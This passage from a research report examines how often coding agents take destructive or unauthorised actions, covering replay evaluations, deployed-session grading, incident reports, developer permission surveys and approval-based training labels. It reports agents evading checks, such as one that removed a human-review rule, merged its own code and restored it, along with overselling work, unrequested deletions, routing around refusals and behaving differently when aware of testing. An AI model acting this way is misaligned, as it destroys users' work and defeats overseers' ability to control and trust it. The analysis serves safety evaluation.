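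A difference that large seems less likely for deletions than for deception. A command that removes a cloud volume appears in the session regardless of what the model wrote beforehand, and OpenAI's evaluations indicate that a monitor could often flag highly destructive actions without seeing any of the model's reasoning. It may be harder to tell whether the deletion was authorised or whether another copy existed.

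### Whether the models recognise a replay

A test is harder for a model to recognise when it starts from the prefix of a real session. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.12% of simulated ChatGPT sessions built from real prefixes and 5.38% of real ChatGPT sessions.

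Coding replays seem less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags.

A rough calculation also suggests that openly expressed suspicion of being tested isn't the main explanation. Astra expressed this suspicion in about 5,200 tasks. To account for the whole gap of 39 flags, the suspicion would need to have prevented 39 severe actions in those tasks, a rate of 0.75%, which is more than five times Sol's overall rate. The calculation doesn't cover unwritten suspicion, which is harder to dismiss given Astra's increased control over its written reasoning.

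### Employees' sessions and customers' sessions

OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because its employees use Codex differently from its customers. Employees work largely on OpenAI's own code and often choose the highest reasoning effort, which may make Sol's persistence worse than for a typical customer. They may also have better backups and tighter access controls than a developer running an agent with full access to a personal computer, as in several of the July losses. The internal rate could be higher or lower than the customers' rate. Even the ratio between two models' rates might differ for customers, if one model is particularly careless in a situation that rarely arises at OpenAI.

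Outsiders can't easily use public data for these tests. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave useful though less accurate forecasts for ChatGPT, but they caution that agents would need separate validation. A public collection of coding sessions would also have to include the state of each workspace, which would often mean publishing private code.

Old sessions also underrepresent the longer tasks and wider access that users give agents as the agents improve. Because the replay covers only the last turn, it misses mistakes that the new model would have made or avoided earlier. For example, a replay of Grigorev's session that began after the agent had overwritten the Terraform state file would test whether a new model noticed the swap before running `terraform destroy`, but not whether that model would have overwritten the file.

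A replayed turn also ends when the agent asks a question, and nobody answers it. The agent avoids a destructive action at that point, whether or not the question was necessary. OpenAI doesn't report how often Sol and Astra asked for permission in the 54,218 tasks, or how many tasks each finished. Some of Astra's lower rate could therefore come from doing less, as the comparisons of tool use among other models showed. Counting questions and finished tasks in the same replays would help separate better judgement from less activity, but only the user who had to answer a question could judge whether it was worth the interruption.

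## Deployed sessions and developers' approval decisions

Developers routinely answer permission requests from coding agents, about their own files and with real consequences. These answers take little effort to collect, so they might supply the human feedback that training lacks on rare dangerous actions. Whether they can depends on how often agents do damage in ordinary use and on what users mean by clicking "approve".

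### How often deployed agents overstep

The best public figures for deployed agents measure behaviour close to unauthorised deletion, not deletion itself. In 2026, researchers used Claude Opus 5 to grade 8,600 real sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own use of coding agents. It applied two written rubrics. One covered monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. The other covered overselling, in which an agent leads the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is.

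A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live or a change that was hard to reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe rating and could overturn it. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one case, the agent removed a project's rule requiring human review before any merge into the main branch, merged its own code and put the rule back. It had told the user only that it was merging, and the merge triggered a deployment.

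Neither figure is a rate of deletions. A dropped table could make a case severe only if the agent had also evaded a check or misreported its work. The rubrics also excluded honest mistakes from the severe category, so a mistake like the one that deleted Shumer's home folder probably wouldn't have counted, however much it destroyed.

The researchers refined the rubrics by checking samples by hand, but they didn't report an error rate for the final grader. If it wrongly marked 1% of innocent sessions as severe, about half of the severe monitor-evasion cases would be false alarms. One user's sessions also accounted for almost half of those cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit code review rules that an agent could break.

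Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures more closely related to data loss. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, using a scale from 0 to 10 on which deleting rows from a production database would score 7. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

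These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its pipeline flags, so the comparison between manual and auto mode could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the pipeline flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 1 in 300 auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would affect at least 6 in 100,000 manual sessions and 8 in 100,000 auto-mode ones. Users also choose their mode, and they may choose differently for risky work.

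### 290 public complaints

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

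Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing harm. Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved writing to files (such as replacing real code with placeholders), 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. Among the reports that said whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable. Among those that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

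Zhong and colleagues also assigned causes, and a report could have several:

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The harness's barriers failed | 147 |
| The agent did something the user didn't intend | 130 |
| The harness's rules were too rigid for the task | 130 |
| Actions went ahead under automatic approval | 80 |
| The agent didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |
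| The agent followed instructions that an attacker had planted | 21 |

Like the individual incidents, these complaints come without a count of sessions, so they can't show how often such harm happens. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but that could reflect more users or a busier bug tracker. People also report permanent losses more readily, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often a loss is unrecoverable. The finding that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately has a similar flaw, because users can't report a loss they haven't noticed.

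The counts can't show how dangerous automatic approval is either. It contributed to 28% of the reports, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The similarity of these figures doesn't establish that automatic approval adds almost no risk, because the reports cover 13 harnesses over two years and include weaknesses that harmed nobody.

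The collection is more useful as a source of test cases. For example, one agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell expands an unescaped `~` to the home folder's path. This case would be easy to add to a set of prepared folders.

### What developers say about permissions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others through professional contacts, Reddit and social media. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to approve other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access.

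One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive. When an agent asks to delete something, the interviewee asks why and, if there is a good reason, prefers to delete it personally.

The respondents were less consistent about reading requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar.

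Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding most of the others because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was similar for those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and for the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be due to chance.

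Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without reading them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

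Both surveys sampled volunteers who already use agents, and both relied on what people say about themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows how far that can differ from what people do. The researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them complete coding tasks with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant dangers, and only two caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. The study was small and concerned insecure code rather than deletions, but it gives reason to doubt that everyone who claims to read permission requests carefully does so.

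### What users approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, put the figure at 93%. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with users' stated wariness about deletion. If 1% of prompts concerned deletions and users refused every one, they could still approve 97% overall. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, and approving those is correct. To learn whether users act on their wariness, a developer would need approval rates for each type of action.

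In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

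The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and users would probably catch fewer dangerous commands that look routine. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan with a similar result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

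### Why an approval is a poor label

Suppose a developer treats every approval as a label for "acceptable action" and every refusal as a label for "unacceptable action". Suppose also that 1% of prompts are dangerous, that users catch 13.6% of those as the testers did, and that they refuse 3% of prompts overall. In 10,000 prompts, the labels would be:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 86 | 14 |
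| Harmless | 9,614 | 286 |

Among approved actions, 0.9% are dangerous, compared with 1% of all actions submitted for approval, so a developer learns almost nothing from an approval about whether an action is dangerous. A refusal is more informative, but fewer than 5% of refused actions are dangerous. Training on all 300 refusals would mostly teach the agent what users dislike for reasons other than danger.

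Users approve dangerous actions less often than harmless ones, 86% of the time compared with 97%. If their mistakes were random, a model trained on enough of these decisions could learn from that difference. But an agent that acts whenever approval is more likely than not would run both kinds of action without asking.

The mistakes are also systematic. Users can recognise `rm -rf /` from the text of the prompt, but they can't tell from `git clean -xfd` whether `experiment.py` is at risk. If the prompt shows only the command, they will approve it at the same rate whether or not the file is at risk, so collecting more answers won't distinguish the two cases.

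Many approval prompts show only the command. Zhong and colleagues point out that approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains. They also reproduce a Codex approval prompt for replacing one word in a file. It contained a dense chain of shell commands and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who chose that option would also have approved later edits with that command.

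Permission given for one task can remain in effect after the task is done. In another report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had consented only to removing duplicates, although a log of settings would suggest consent to deletions in general.

Even a classifier designed to detect consent makes this mistake. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, hasn't agreed to a force push. The researchers who graded the 8,600 sessions used a stricter standard, which few ordinary approvals would meet. They accepted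 a short "yes" as permission to skip a check only if the user clearly knew what they were approving, for example because the agent had just explained it.

Automatic approval lets commands run without a developer judging them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a command runs under such a setting and nobody objects, the log contains no human opinion about it, so counting it as approved would train the agent on a decision that no developer made.

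Discarding those sessions creates a different bias, because the users who still answer prompts aren't typical. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. The remaining labels would come disproportionately from cautious users. That might be an advantage, but the labels would provide little information about the sessions where agents have the most freedom.

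Rewarding approvals would also give the agent an incentive to obtain them, for example by asking late in a session, when users are tired, or by describing a deletion as "tidying up". If refusals lowered its score, it could ask less often. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still within the limits they had set. The other route might have been legitimate, but training on refusals alone could also reward an agent for taking one that wasn't.

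### Refusals with reasons

A user may refuse a deletion because the target is wrong, because the deletion isn't part of the task, or because they would rather do it themselves. Only the first two reasons mean the agent chose badly. The interviewee who personally carries out justified deletions would refuse even if the agent had chosen the right file.

A one-tap reason would separate these cases and could also record how far the refusal extends. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between telling an agent not to read a particular password file and telling it not to try anything that needs the password. An agent that receives only "no" can't tell which the user meant. However, users who give reasons are probably more careful than average, and a tired user may tap whichever reason is easiest to reach.

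Refusals are also scarce. To test its classifier on real cases, Anthropic looked for sessions in which an employee had refused a dangerous action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This yielded 52 actions, compared with 10,000 tool calls in its sample of ordinary internal traffic. The classifier let through about nine of the 52 (17%), but with so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Fifty-two examples can reveal a serious weakness, but they would be very little training data for an agent that works with files, databases and cloud services.

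A developer could collect more refusals by asking people about fewer, riskier actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier catches 83% of real overeager actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary ones. If 100 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about 83 of them and 40 harmless ones. If a user saw only those 123 requests, about two-thirds would be dangerous, and the user would have much less reason to approve them by habit.

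Auto mode normally returns a block to the agent, which looks for a safer approach, and stops to involve the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Asking more often would bring back some of the interruptions that the mode is meant to remove. The labels would also leave out dangerous actions that the classifier doesn't catch, such as the 17 it missed, because users wouldn't be asked about them.

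Rejected plans are another possible source. With a rejection rate of p, one yes-or-no answer carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is about 0.19 bits for a permission prompt at 3% and 0.96 bits for a plan at 39%, or five times as much. Much of it may concern design choices instead of safety. A plan also comes before the agent has discovered most of the facts, so it might include "clean the folder" without mentioning `experiment.py`.

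### Undo events

A user who restores a deleted file has usually seen the consequence of deleting it, which the person answering the approval prompt could only imagine. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that would make such reversals easy to record. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it can take a snapshot after every command. The user can reject a deletion after seeing it in a list of changes.

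The agent can use the same information. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit its goal, but they stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it, with fewer interruptions.

Training data could pair a rejected deletion with the state of the folder just before the command, which would give a grader context that an ordinary approval lacks. An accepted deletion is a weaker label because users may approve a long list of changes without reading it.

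Undo events record only what users can undo, so they miss the same remote changes that local snapshots miss. An agent trained only on undo events could learn to be careful with local files but careless with cloud services. Users also undo good work when they change their minds, so a restored file doesn't always mean the agent overstepped.

### Later complaints

A complaint can reveal damage that nobody noticed at the time and that an approval at the prompt will miss. In about 10% of Zhong and colleagues' reports where users' awareness was known, the user discovered the harm only later.

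A late complaint can be hard to trace to the right action. A user who discovers a week later that a table is missing may not know whether an agent, a colleague or an old script removed it. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents (41 of 203) reported logging or auditing what their agents did. If the developer penalises every agent that touched the database that week, most of the penalties will be wrong.

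Complaints also depend on luck, as preference comparisons do, because nobody complains about a careless deletion that did no harm. To correct for this, a reviewer could search for other sessions with the same kind of unchecked deletion that drew a complaint and label them all.

### Measuring whether users are paying attention

A developer could also keep ordinary approvals but estimate how reliable each one is. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a harness could do this by occasionally showing users a dangerous request that could never run and measuring how often they catch it at different points in a session. Approvals from points where users catch half of these requests would deserve far more weight than approvals from points where they catch 5%.

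Users who discover these tests may stop trusting the prompts, or may become more watchful for a while, which would make the estimate too optimistic. The results would also cover only the dangers the developer chose to display. A user who always catches a fake `rm -rf /` may still approve `npm test` when the settings point to the live database.
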